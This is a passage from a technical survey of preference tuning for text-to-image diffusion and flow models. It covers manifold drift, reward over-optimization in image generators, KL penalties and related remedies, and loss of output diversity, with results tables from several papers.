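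The guarantee covers only one pair and a very small step, and it strictly holds only for the weight gradients. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens where the loss curves strongly. They trained the models on Pick-a-Pic v2, generated images for the HPSv2 benchmark's test prompts and rated them with automatic scorers (PickScores here are multiplied by 100).

| Model | Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
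|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.88 | 0.270 | −0.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fine-tuning on preferred images | 21.68 | 0.284 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.274 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 21.74 | 0.283 | 0.62 |
| SDXL | None | 22.90 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| SDXL | Fine-tuning on preferred images | 22.28 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
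| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 22.88 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 23.08 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard greatly improves Diffusion-DPO, but fine-tuning on the preferred images does about as well. The two methods are similar because Fu and colleagues set μ to 0.9 for this model, so when the two prediction errors are equal, λ is 0.1, which removes nine-tenths of the push away from the rejected image. On SDXL, fine-tuning makes the model worse on all three scores, while the safeguarded loss still improves it slightly.

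### Manifold drift

Rising errors show that the model fits its training images less well, but they don't show where its new outputs lie. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for flow models. It starts from the manifold hypothesis, which is that natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, while almost every random array of pixel values looks like static. Let M_0 be the surface that the reference model's outputs cover. A tuned model shows manifold drift if some of its outputs lie off M_0.

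Their theorem concerns how one training step changes one output. With the starting noise fixed, the reference model's output is a point on M_0, and the training step moves it. If that movement has a component perpendicular to the surface, every sufficiently small step takes the output off M_0, because the surface curves too little over that distance to meet it. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.01 along the tangent ends 0.00005 from the circle, while a step of 0.01 straight outward ends 0.01 from it.

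This condition is sufficient for drift, but the theorem doesn't imply that every Flow-DPO update has a perpendicular component. The theorem also applies to any loss, including ordinary fine-tuning.

The argument against Flow-DPO in particular is less formal. Minimizing the velocity error on real images leads, at the optimum, to the distribution of real images, and minimizing it on preferred images leads to the preferred part of the surface. Flow-DPO also subtracts the error on rejected images, which pushes the model away from them without specifying where it should go instead.

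A simple case shows how this can push outputs off the surface. At high noise, the same x_t could come from either image, with target velocities v_w and v_l. Leaving out log σ and the reference terms, the loss at that point is

‖v_θ − v_w‖² − ‖v_θ − v_l‖².

Without log σ, the squared v_θ terms in the loss cancel, leaving a linear function of v_θ with no minimum. Training moves the model's one-step estimate of the finished image, x_t − t v_θ, in the direction from the rejected image to the preferred one, and continues past the preferred image. If we picture realistic images as points on a curved surface, a straight line through two of them generally leaves that surface. Restoring log σ slows the movement as the margin grows but never reverses it.

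Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a similar explanation of what goes wrong in Diffusion-DPO. They trained a small diffusion model on a circle in 32-dimensional space, then tuned it to prefer the right half. At any point on the circle, 31 of the 32 independent directions lead off it. Diffusion-DPO and two related losses moved points towards the right half but left many of them off the circle.

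Wang and colleagues blame the ordinary squared error, which weights all directions equally. Their method weights each direction by how sharply the reference model's noise estimate changes along it. The estimate changes quickly with movement off the surface and slowly with movement along it, so the method restrains movement off the surface more. On average, it won more than 60% of comparisons against earlier alignment methods.

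### Anchoring on the preferred output

A more direct remedy is to penalize a poor fit to the preferred output, regardless of the rejected one. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO-Positive and the training of Llama models both do this for language. For images, *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) presents MaPO, which uses no reference model and adds the ordinary denoising loss on preferred images. On a public leaderboard where anonymous users compare images, SDXL tuned with MaPO ranked 7th of 25 models in June 2024, while the original SDXL ranked 18th and the version tuned with Diffusion-DPO ranked 20th.

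Han and colleagues build the anchor into the preference loss. With Δ_w = d_θ(x_w) − d_ref(x_w) for the change in velocity error on the preferred image, and Δ_l for the change on the rejected one, their ThermoDPO loss is

L = E[ τ log( 1 + exp((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + exp((1 − t)² d_θ(x_w)/τ) ) ], with τ = t/β.

Without the last exponential, this would be a rescaled Flow-DPO loss. The extra term grows with the absolute error on the preferred image. (This is the weighted version used in the experiments. The original multiplies the whole loss by t², which nearly removes the anchor at the end of generation.)

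If we treat the errors from the opening example as velocity errors late in generation, where (1 − t)² is close to 1, and set τ to 0.02, the loss starts at 0.100. The update that DPO rewarded, with errors of 0.110 and 0.150, raises the loss to 0.110, while the better update, with errors of 0.060 and 0.100, lowers it to 0.061.

Han and colleagues prove that the original version's loss limits how far the model's one-jump reconstruction of a preferred image can lie from the data surface. The weighted version has a similar bound that depends on t. Both bounds apply to noisy copies of training images, not to images generated from fresh noise. Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred images has the same kind of bound.

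Their main toy experiment uses a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions and a dip between them as the rejected one. Samples within a vertical distance of 0.15 count as on the surface. The score averages the fraction of samples on the surface and the fraction that are both on the surface and in a preferred region. The comparison includes *Linear-DPO* (2026), which replaces log σ with a linear utility and slowly updates the reference model. The table shows each method at its highest-scoring β, plus Flow-DPO at β = 1.

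| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred samples | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% | 0.858 |
| Flow-DPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Flow-DPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% | 0.629 |
| Flow-DPO with a KL-style penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% | 0.666 |
| Flow-DPO with fine-tuning term | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% | 0.857 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 42.2% | 91.3% | 37.5% | 0.644 |
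| Linear-DPO | 85.8% | 78.0% | 74.3% | 0.761 |
| ThermoDPO | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% | 0.899 |

With a weak restraint, Flow-DPO moves almost every sample to the preferred side, but none stay on the surface. It scores highest, 0.629, when the restraint is so strong that the model learns little of the preference. Adding a supervised term raises the score to 0.857, but the supervised term alone reaches 0.858, so Flow-DPO's use of the rejected samples doesn't improve the score in this test. ThermoDPO does better with the same 10,000 training steps. Fine-tuning alone later reached 0.954 with 100,000 steps, but Han and colleagues don't report a ThermoDPO run of that length.

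The experiment on real images started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model generated 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts, and a text reader ranked them by how accurately they showed the requested words. One good and one bad image for each prompt became a training pair. The results below use the model's stronger guidance setting, 4.5. HPSv3 and UniReward are learned scorers.

| Method | Text | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
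|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| Flow-DPO with KL-style penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| Flow-DPO with fine-tuning term | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

ThermoDPO has the largest average gain across the four scores, 16.0%, but most of that comes from a 47.5% gain in the text score, which was the training reward. Its average gain on the other three is 5.5%, compared with 9.0% for fine-tuning on preferred images. The anchor therefore improves text much more than fine-tuning does, but general quality slightly less.

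The comparison between Flow-DPO and fine-tuning is the best evidence that the rejected images cause harm. Both methods learned from the same preferred images, but only Flow-DPO damaged the other scores. But the size of the damage depends on guidance. At a guidance setting of 2.0, Flow-DPO beat the untuned model on every measure except GenEval, where the score fell from 0.53 to 0.49.

Manifold drift is one possible explanation for the lower scores, but nobody measured how far these images lay from the manifold. The human evaluation adds little evidence because a single person, one of the paper's authors, compared images for 30 prompts.

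### When the reference model is weak

Han and colleagues argue that preference tuning should never take a model outside the reference model's support, the set of outputs to which the reference model gives nonzero probability. They call such drift "theoretically illegal" because the KL-penalized optimum π_opt never leaves that set, though they accept that leaving it can help a weak model.

The rule follows from the objective, but it rules out very little in a real flow model. Gaussian noise covers the whole space, and a smooth, invertible flow maps it to outputs, so every possible image has nonzero density. With a small enough β, a high reward can make a very rare image common without breaking the rule. M_0 is best understood as the region where the reference model puts nearly all of its probability.

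For a weak model, that region differs from the surface of real images, and leaving the region may improve the outputs. ThermoDPO would allow this, because its anchor pulls the model towards the preferred images wherever they come from. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 experiment couldn't test this, since the reference model had generated all the preferred images.

Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning results come closer to a test. Fine-tuning on images from Pick-a-Pic v2, some of which were generated by SDXL variants, raised the ImageReward of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from −0.05 to 0.66 but lowered SDXL's from 0.90 to 0.85. The weaker model gained from imitating images it would seldom have produced, while the stronger one lost quality, so the benefit of an anchor depends on how good the preferred images are.

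Hong and colleagues studied what happens when the reference model is far from the preferred style. They built 1,000 pairs for each of two styles, cartoon and pixel art, with a realistic image as the rejected one. Diffusion-DPO barely learned the cartoon style, even when they lowered β from 2,500 to 50. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred MaPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in at least 73% of comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning also lost to MaPO, even though it has no reference model, so the reference isn't the only obstacle. SDXL had generated the preferred images from prompts that named the style, so it could already produce such images but rarely did when the prompt didn't name the style.

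Kang and colleagues let the reference model change within a limit. Together with their changes to how timesteps are weighted, this raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate over the original model from 64.9% to 78.2% on PartiPrompts, a standard set of test prompts. The limit applies only to the reference model's denoising loss on a sample of preferred images, so it doesn't confine outputs to the original model's range.

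## Reward over-optimization in image generators

Training an image generator to raise a proxy reward usually improves the images at first. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the images get worse. This is reward over-optimization, which many papers call reward hacking. Flaws in the scorer are the main cause, but the training method affects how quickly and how far a model exploits them.

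### The proxy and the true reward

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a formal definition. Let r be the proxy reward and r_true the true reward, which measures what people actually want. The proxy is hackable relative to the reference model if

E_π[r_true] < E_ref[r_true] for some model π that maximizes E_π[r].

A model with the best possible proxy score can be worse than the model it was tuned from. Real training runs stop well short of that maximum, so researchers look for the point where the proxy still rises but the true reward, r_true, begins to fall. A model past that point may still be better than the original. Nobody can compute r_true, so researchers must use human judgment instead. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), for example, defines reward hacking as rising scores on images that people judge to be worse.

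Over-optimization differs from diversity loss, since a model can produce a hundred different street scenes that are all bad. It also differs from manifold drift, which a pairwise loss can cause without any scorer. A model asked for an apple in a busy market can exploit an object detector by producing an apple on a white background, even though that picture looks like many real photographs. Papers often blur these terms. Liu and colleagues, for example, count a fall in variety as reward hacking.

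### How rewards distort images

Black and colleagues published two early examples of over-optimization. When they rewarded a model for large JPEG files, it eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. Noise is hard to compress, so the reward measured file size correctly, but it didn't require the image to show an animal. In the other example, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward depended on how LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the image. The generator learned to write the number into the picture, as in one image with "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

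In a third case, training on how well images fit their prompts made nearly all of them look like cartoons or artwork. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, or that the pretraining data shows animals doing household chores mostly in cartoons. This case is harder to classify because only the first explanation involves an exploited reward.

Rewarding an image generator for accurate text can ruin the rest of the image. When He and colleagues trained a model with Flow-GRPO on text accuracy, without a KL penalty, and asked for a storefront with a word on it, the images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visual artifacts. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows images from successive stages of similar training, in which the lettering takes up more and more of the picture until little of the scene remains. When Liang, Zhang and Yang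 (2026) used GenEval as the only reward in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, the images often had the right objects but little or no background.

Aesthetic and preference scorers push images towards a particular look. Black and colleagues' aesthetic reward turned natural-looking animals into drawings. *NormGuard* lists over-sharpening, color bias and unnatural lighting as typical results of training on PickScore or HPS, the family of scorers that includes HPSv2. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that HPS led to oversaturated colors. They tuned Janus-Pro, which isn't a diffusion model, so their results are better evidence about the scorers than about diffusion training.

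### What the scorers miss

Hong and colleagues also tested the scorers on 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. They checked which image each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. ImageReward was the most accurate of the eight existing scorers at 68%, while HPS reached 53% and the aesthetic scorer 42%. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

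Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and merged bodies under every reward they trained on, including HPS combined with the object detector. If a scorer barely penalizes such faults, training does little to prevent them. They therefore added a reward based on a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that an image contains no artifacts. This reward was correct on 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the realism score on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

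GRPO can magnify small scoring errors because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) identifies this normalization as a cause of reward hacking in its own right. In its experiments with training on text accuracy, removing the division raised the score on HPSv3, which wasn't used in training, from 8.11 to 8.32 and left text accuracy almost unchanged. But the untuned model scored 9.70, so normalization explains only a small part of the drop in HPSv3.

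### Exploitable reward gradients

Methods such as DRaFT change an image in the direction that raises the score fastest, which need not improve the image visibly. Suppose a color image consists of 786,432 numbers between 0 and 1, and the score has a slope of 0.001 with respect to each. Shifting every number by 0.004 in the direction that raises the score would change the image by about one brightness level on a screen, which nobody would notice, but would raise the score by about 3.1.

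*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses reward over-optimization by taking gradients from a more robust version of the reward model. According to *NormGuard*, the method flattens the reward landscape, so small changes to the image or the reward model's weights affect the score less. Score gains that depend on an exact pattern of pixels then influence training less.

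Training can also exploit a reward without using its gradient, as the Flow-GRPO runs on text accuracy did.

### When clipping fails

Policy gradient methods clip ρ, the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a denoising step, but this ratio tends to fall below one. Wang and colleagues found that in Flow-GRPO clipping therefore works on only one side. Write Δ for the difference between the old and new means, μ_old − μ_θ, and h for the step size. Then

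log ρ = −‖Δ‖² / (2σ_t² h) − Δ·ε / (σ_t √h).

The first term, which is never positive, causes the shift. Ratios therefore seldom reach the upper limit that restrains updates towards high-scoring images. In the Flow-GRPO run that Wang and colleagues measured, no ratio exceeded the upper limit, while many fell below the lower limit at the last denoising step. Training could thus keep reinforcing an image with a mistakenly high score.

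Their method, GRPO-Guard, replaces log ρ with

σ_t √h [ log ρ + ‖Δ‖² / (2σ_t² h) ] = −Δ·ε.

This removes the negative shift and the part of the scale that depends on the noise level, so one clipping range works for all steps. GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by h. In Flow-GRPO, the largest gradients occurred at the least noisy steps and were about 20 times the smallest. The changes reduced that ratio to about 2.5.

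In the table, quality is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untuned model scores 1. The baseline is Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev.

| Model | Training reward | Reward, baseline | Quality, baseline | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
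| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Text | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PickScore | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Text | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard preserves more image quality at about the same reward, but on GenEval the tuned Stable Diffusion model still scores well below the original on quality. Human evaluators comparing 100 image pairs also preferred GRPO-Guard's overall quality on the GenEval and text tasks. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so the baseline is weaker than the published version of Flow-GRPO. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct a flawed scorer.

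An earlier method, TDPO-R, also changes the training process. It trains a critic, a network that evaluates intermediate denoising steps. According to *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), the critic's most active neurons show primacy bias, a tendency to overfit to data from early in training. TDPO-R therefore resets those neurons periodically. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares its own method with TDPO, the version without resets, and reports that at a similar reward, TDPO's images had lost much of their meaning and variety.

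### What a KL penalty costs

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without one, then generated images from the varied prompts in DrawBench. Their metrics included DeQA, which scores images for distortions and other low-level flaws.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Reward after training | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
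| None | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On the two narrow rewards, the penalty prevents most of the damage at almost no cost in the final reward.

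Black and colleagues had suggested, citing work on language models, that a KL penalty might have the same effect as early stopping. If so, runs with and without the penalty would produce equally good images whenever their rewards were equal, and the penalty would only slow training. The final scores are not enough to test this, because the unpenalized model may have kept getting worse after it first reached 0.95. Liu and colleagues also compared the training curves and concluded that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. With a suitable penalty, the model reached the same high reward and kept its image quality, though training took longer.

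Liang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, because their runs with and without the penalty showed similar faults at similar rewards. However, they used a different algorithm, turned off classifier-free guidance, and described the comparison only qualitatively. Liu and colleagues' evidence is stronger, but it depends on careful tuning. They chose β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, and still saw reward hacking on some prompts.

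The penalty can slow training considerably. He et al. compared GRPO runs on GenEval that differed only in the penalty. After 2,000 steps, the model trained without it scored 0.94, while the model trained with β = 0.01 scored 0.81. A strong penalty also made models slower to learn new skills. When models trained to draw one to nine objects were asked for ten, the original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training without a penalty raised this to 28%, but with β = 0.04 it rose only to 9%.

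### Penalizing only suspicious images

He et al. argue that a uniform penalty restrains the model even where the proxy reward is right. Favoring higher-scoring images causes harm only if the proxy ranks them wrongly.

The GARDO method applies a KL penalty only to the images whose proxy scores look most suspicious, about 10% of each batch. To calculate an image's suspicion score, it takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy and subtracts the average share that it beats on two other scorers, Aesthetic and ImageReward. For example, if the proxy is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other scorers has a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

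GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. This keeps the penalty from growing so large that it stops progress, but the penalty no longer limits how far the model moves from the original. A third part of the method rewards variety among good images. The table compares GARDO with ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation only in the rows marked "with division".

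| Training reward | Method | Steps | Reward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| Text | GRPO with division, no KL | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 |
| Text | GRPO, no KL | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
| Text | GRPO, β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| Text | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| GenEval | GRPO with division, no KL | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
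| GenEval | GRPO, no KL | 2,000 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| GenEval | GRPO, β = 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

GARDO learns about as fast as unpenalized training and avoids most of the damage to image quality. On GenEval, however, its quality scores are below those of the uniformly penalized model and slightly below those of the original model. When training on text continued to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96 but HPSv3 fell to 9.51.

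He and colleagues also report Aesthetic and ImageReward scores as unseen tests, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses the same two scorers to decide which images to penalize. Running the scorers adds little work for images, though He and colleagues leave open whether the approach will scale to video. The method also depends on the scorers disagreeing. In Hong and colleagues' artifact test, Aesthetic chose the better image only 42% of the time and ImageReward 68%, so many structural faults would probably escape the penalty.

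### Training on several rewards

Another approach is to include other qualities in the reward. Liang and colleagues train a critic that predicts each reward separately from the noisy image, which avoids mixing rewards with different scales. When they added HPS to GenEval, the model drew richer scenes and still included the requested objects. The faults appeared later and were milder, but they returned with long enough training, so Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping.

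Training on several rewards at once can also lower the scores on individual rewards. In 300 training iterations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO reached 0.96 on GenEval when that was the only reward, but only 0.77 when training was split equally among GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Liang and colleagues' own method fell less on GenEval, from 0.98 to 0.92, but its HPSv2.1 score was 0.31, compared with 0.36 when trained on HPSv2.1 alone.

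An unequal mixture tried by He and colleagues, with a weight of 0.8 on text accuracy and 0.1 each on Aesthetic and ImageReward, raised text accuracy much more slowly than GARDO did. Additional rewards also can't help with a fault that none of them measures. Hong and colleagues still got oversaturated colors when they combined HPS with an object detector.

### Blending two models during generation

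Developers can also adjust the strength of tuning after training. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, run the reference model and the tuned model at every sampling step and combine their velocities:

v = (1 − w) v_ref + w v_θ.

Setting w = 0 gives the reference model, and w = 1 gives the tuned one. Values in between weaken the tuning, and values above 1 strengthen it.

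The method follows from the implicit reward of noisy images, β log(p_θ / p_ref). Its gradient is β (s_θ − s_ref), where s is the gradient of each model's log-density. Adding w/β times this gradient to s_ref gives (1 − w) s_ref + w s_θ, and velocities combine in the same way. At the end of generation, the blended score corresponds to a distribution proportional to p_ref^(1−w) p_θ^w. If the tuned model has reached the optimum p_ref exp(r/β), this becomes

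p_ref exp(w r / β),

which is the optimum for a penalty weight of β/w. Setting w = 0.5 therefore has the effect of doubling β.

Jin and colleagues applied this to a Flow-GRPO model trained for text accuracy.

| Blending weight w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

With w = 0.4, the blend keeps about 71% of the accuracy gain with 60% of the aesthetic loss. Raising w from 1 to 2.8 doubles the aesthetic loss and adds another 4.4 points of accuracy. Stronger tuning doesn't always raise the training reward either. In a model tuned to produce large JPEG files, file size peaked at 1.43 times that of the original model's images with w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 times with w = 3.

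Blending needs no further training, but it requires storing two models and running both at every step. The result of β/w is only approximate, because the blended score at intermediate times isn't exactly the score of a noisy version of the target distribution, and because GRPO's optimum has a different form from the one in the derivation. Blending also can't separate real improvements from exploited flaws, so it weakens or strengthens both.

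*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* applies the same formula to Diffusion-DPO. Because w can amplify a small change, the model needs only brief tuning and has less time to overfit. In a second version, one copy of the model trains on preferred images and another on rejected ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss. The sampler adds the difference between their predictions to the reference prediction, so training never pushes a network away from an image. Both versions achieved higher rewards, lower FID and more variety than Diffusion-DPO, but the second requires three models during generation.

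### Why a second scorer is weak evidence

Most of these studies check for over-optimization by scoring images with models that weren't used in training. A drop in those scores is a useful warning. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" fell within 25,000 reward evaluations, which showed that over-optimization had begun.

A rise in the scores is much less informative, because learned scorers share many of their errors. PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, and the aesthetic scorer uses CLIP's features. Suppose each scorer's rating is the true quality plus an error, and two scorers share half their error. Each point that training gains by exploiting the first scorer's error would then raise the second scorer's rating by half a point.

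When Wang and colleagues trained a model on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, average quality as rated by three other scorers rose by 16%, yet the images showed distorted bodies and almost the same face for every random seed. Liu and colleagues also found that when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, image quality scores held up while the images converged on a single style. They suggest that PickScore overlaps with the scorers they used for evaluation. Those scorers also rate one image at a time, so their scores don't measure how alike the images are.

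Rule-based checks are useful because their errors have different causes from those of learned reward models. Hong and colleagues' HPS-trained model improved on both HPS and the aesthetic score, but an object detector showed that it got worse at including the right objects. However, a rule only tests what its designers thought of. Wang and colleagues' PickScore-trained model improved slightly on GenEval and text accuracy even though it produced distorted bodies.

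People can notice faults that nobody wrote a rule for, but their judgments are slow and expensive to collect. How researchers choose the images also matters. Black and colleagues took their qualitative results from the last version of each model before its images deteriorated, which they judged by eye, so those samples can't show how quickly over-optimization sets in. Evaluators also need to see several images from the same prompt side by side, because a model that always draws the same attractive face can win every comparison if they see only one at a time.

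## Loss of diversity and mode collapse

A preference-tuned image generator often produces nearly the same picture each time it gets the same prompt. Diversity loss is a drop in the variety of outputs for one prompt. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which almost all outputs belong to a single mode, meaning a cluster of similar outputs that the model produces often.

Some loss of variety is intended. If a prompt asks for four dogs and the reference model sometimes draws three, tuning should remove those images. The problem is losing variety among images that were all acceptable. (Loss of movement in videos is a separate fault, and for robots it isn't obvious that less varied actions do any harm.)

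### Measuring variety

The simplest way to measure diversity is to generate several images from one prompt, turn each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content), and average the distances between pairs. The embeddings often come from CLIP or DreamSim, a network designed to match human judgments of similarity.

The Vendi Score estimates how many different images a set contains. For n images, it is exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the images, divided by n. Eight identical images score 1, and eight with nothing in common score 8. Four copies of one image and four of an unrelated one score 2.

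Recall is the share of the reference model's images that lie close to some image from the tuned model, so it measures how much of the reference model's range remains after tuning. FID between the two models' images is a cruder measure of lost diversity, because it also rises when the images change style but stay just as varied. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore propose a distance that compares only how widely the embeddings of each set of images are spread.

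In *FlowCPO*, Han and colleagues found that stronger classifier-free guidance improved quality but lowered the per-prompt Vendi Score. A fair comparison of these numbers therefore needs a baseline with the same guidance strength.

### How β controls variety

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective at two values of β. The last column gives the Vendi Score, assuming the outputs have nothing in common.

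| | A | B | C | Average reward | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.0 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 1.2 |

For β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by e^0, e^1 and e^2 gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. Mild tuning makes this model more varied because it favors outputs that the reference model rarely produced, but strong tuning nearly eliminates A and B.

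In general, the ratio between two outputs is

π_opt(i) / π_opt(j) = [π_ref(i) / π_ref(j)] exp((r_i − r_j) / β).

As β approaches zero, any lead in reward makes this ratio grow without limit, so if there is a single best output, it takes all the probability. When two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio keeps its value from the reference model, however small β is. If B and C both had a reward of 2, the optimal probabilities at β = 0.25 would be 0.0005, 0.75 and 0.25, with B still three times as likely as C. If all three rewards were equal, the optimum would be the reference model itself.

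A learned scorer almost never gives two images exactly the same score, so with a weak restraint, training can make the model almost certain to produce the image that scores slightly higher. An exact check, such as whether an image has the right lettering, produces many ties because every image that passes gets full marks. Collapse should therefore be worse with learned scorers than with exact checks.

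The Flow-GRPO experiments fit this prediction. When Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, training on the exact checks mainly hurt image quality, whereas training on PickScore, their human-preference task, reduced variety until different starting noise gave nearly the same image. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, but the evidence consists of sample images. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes the study for not measuring diversity.

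### Is the reward to blame?

Clark and colleagues blamed "deficiencies in existing rewards" for the collapse of the DRaFT models they trained with the aesthetic scorer, and tried two fixes. They first applied dropout to the scorer, randomly switching off parts of its network, but even a rate of 95% didn't prevent the collapse. Rewarding differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylized.

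Jena and colleagues argue that better rewards can't prevent collapse, because it follows from maximizing expected reward. Expected reward is an average, so it can't exceed the highest reward any image gets, and it reaches that value only if all the probability lies on top-scoring images. If there is just one such image, the model that maximizes expected reward generates only that image. This also explains the dropout result. An image's average score over all the random dropouts is a fixed number, so dropout only replaces one reward with another, which has its own top-scoring image.

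The proof is sound, but it applies only to an objective without a KL penalty, so it doesn't show that collapse is unavoidable in general. DRaFT's objective had no such penalty, but Jena and colleagues also list DPO among the methods covered, and DPO's objective includes one. When the penalty's weight, β, is above zero, the optimal model can still produce every output that the reference model can. The proof also describes the end point of training, and real runs usually stop well before it.

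Jena and colleagues consider the case where several images tie for the highest reward. Any mixture of the tied images is then optimal, but they assume that the reward isn't flat at its maximum, so few images tie. This is plausible for a learned scorer but false for a spelling check, where countless images share the top score. Maximizing such a reward without a penalty allows the model to generate varied images, but doesn't prevent it from collapsing to a few of them.

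The argument also depends on the reward being computed for each image separately. A reward computed for a whole set of images can be highest when the set is varied, and Clark and colleagues tried to achieve this with their second repair.

The two explanations therefore overlap. Jena and colleagues are right that a more accurate scorer would still favor a single image if it detected even a tiny difference in quality. But people who want variety don't care about tiny differences, so a scorer that scores equally acceptable images differently is deficient in Clark and colleagues' sense. A better reward would have to score those images equally or include variety in the score.

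### Outputs that training stops sampling

The optimum explains where training is heading, but variety can also disappear on the way. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe training as competition between modes. If mode k has a share w_k of the outputs and an average reward r_k, then

dw_k/dτ = w_k (r_k − r_avg),

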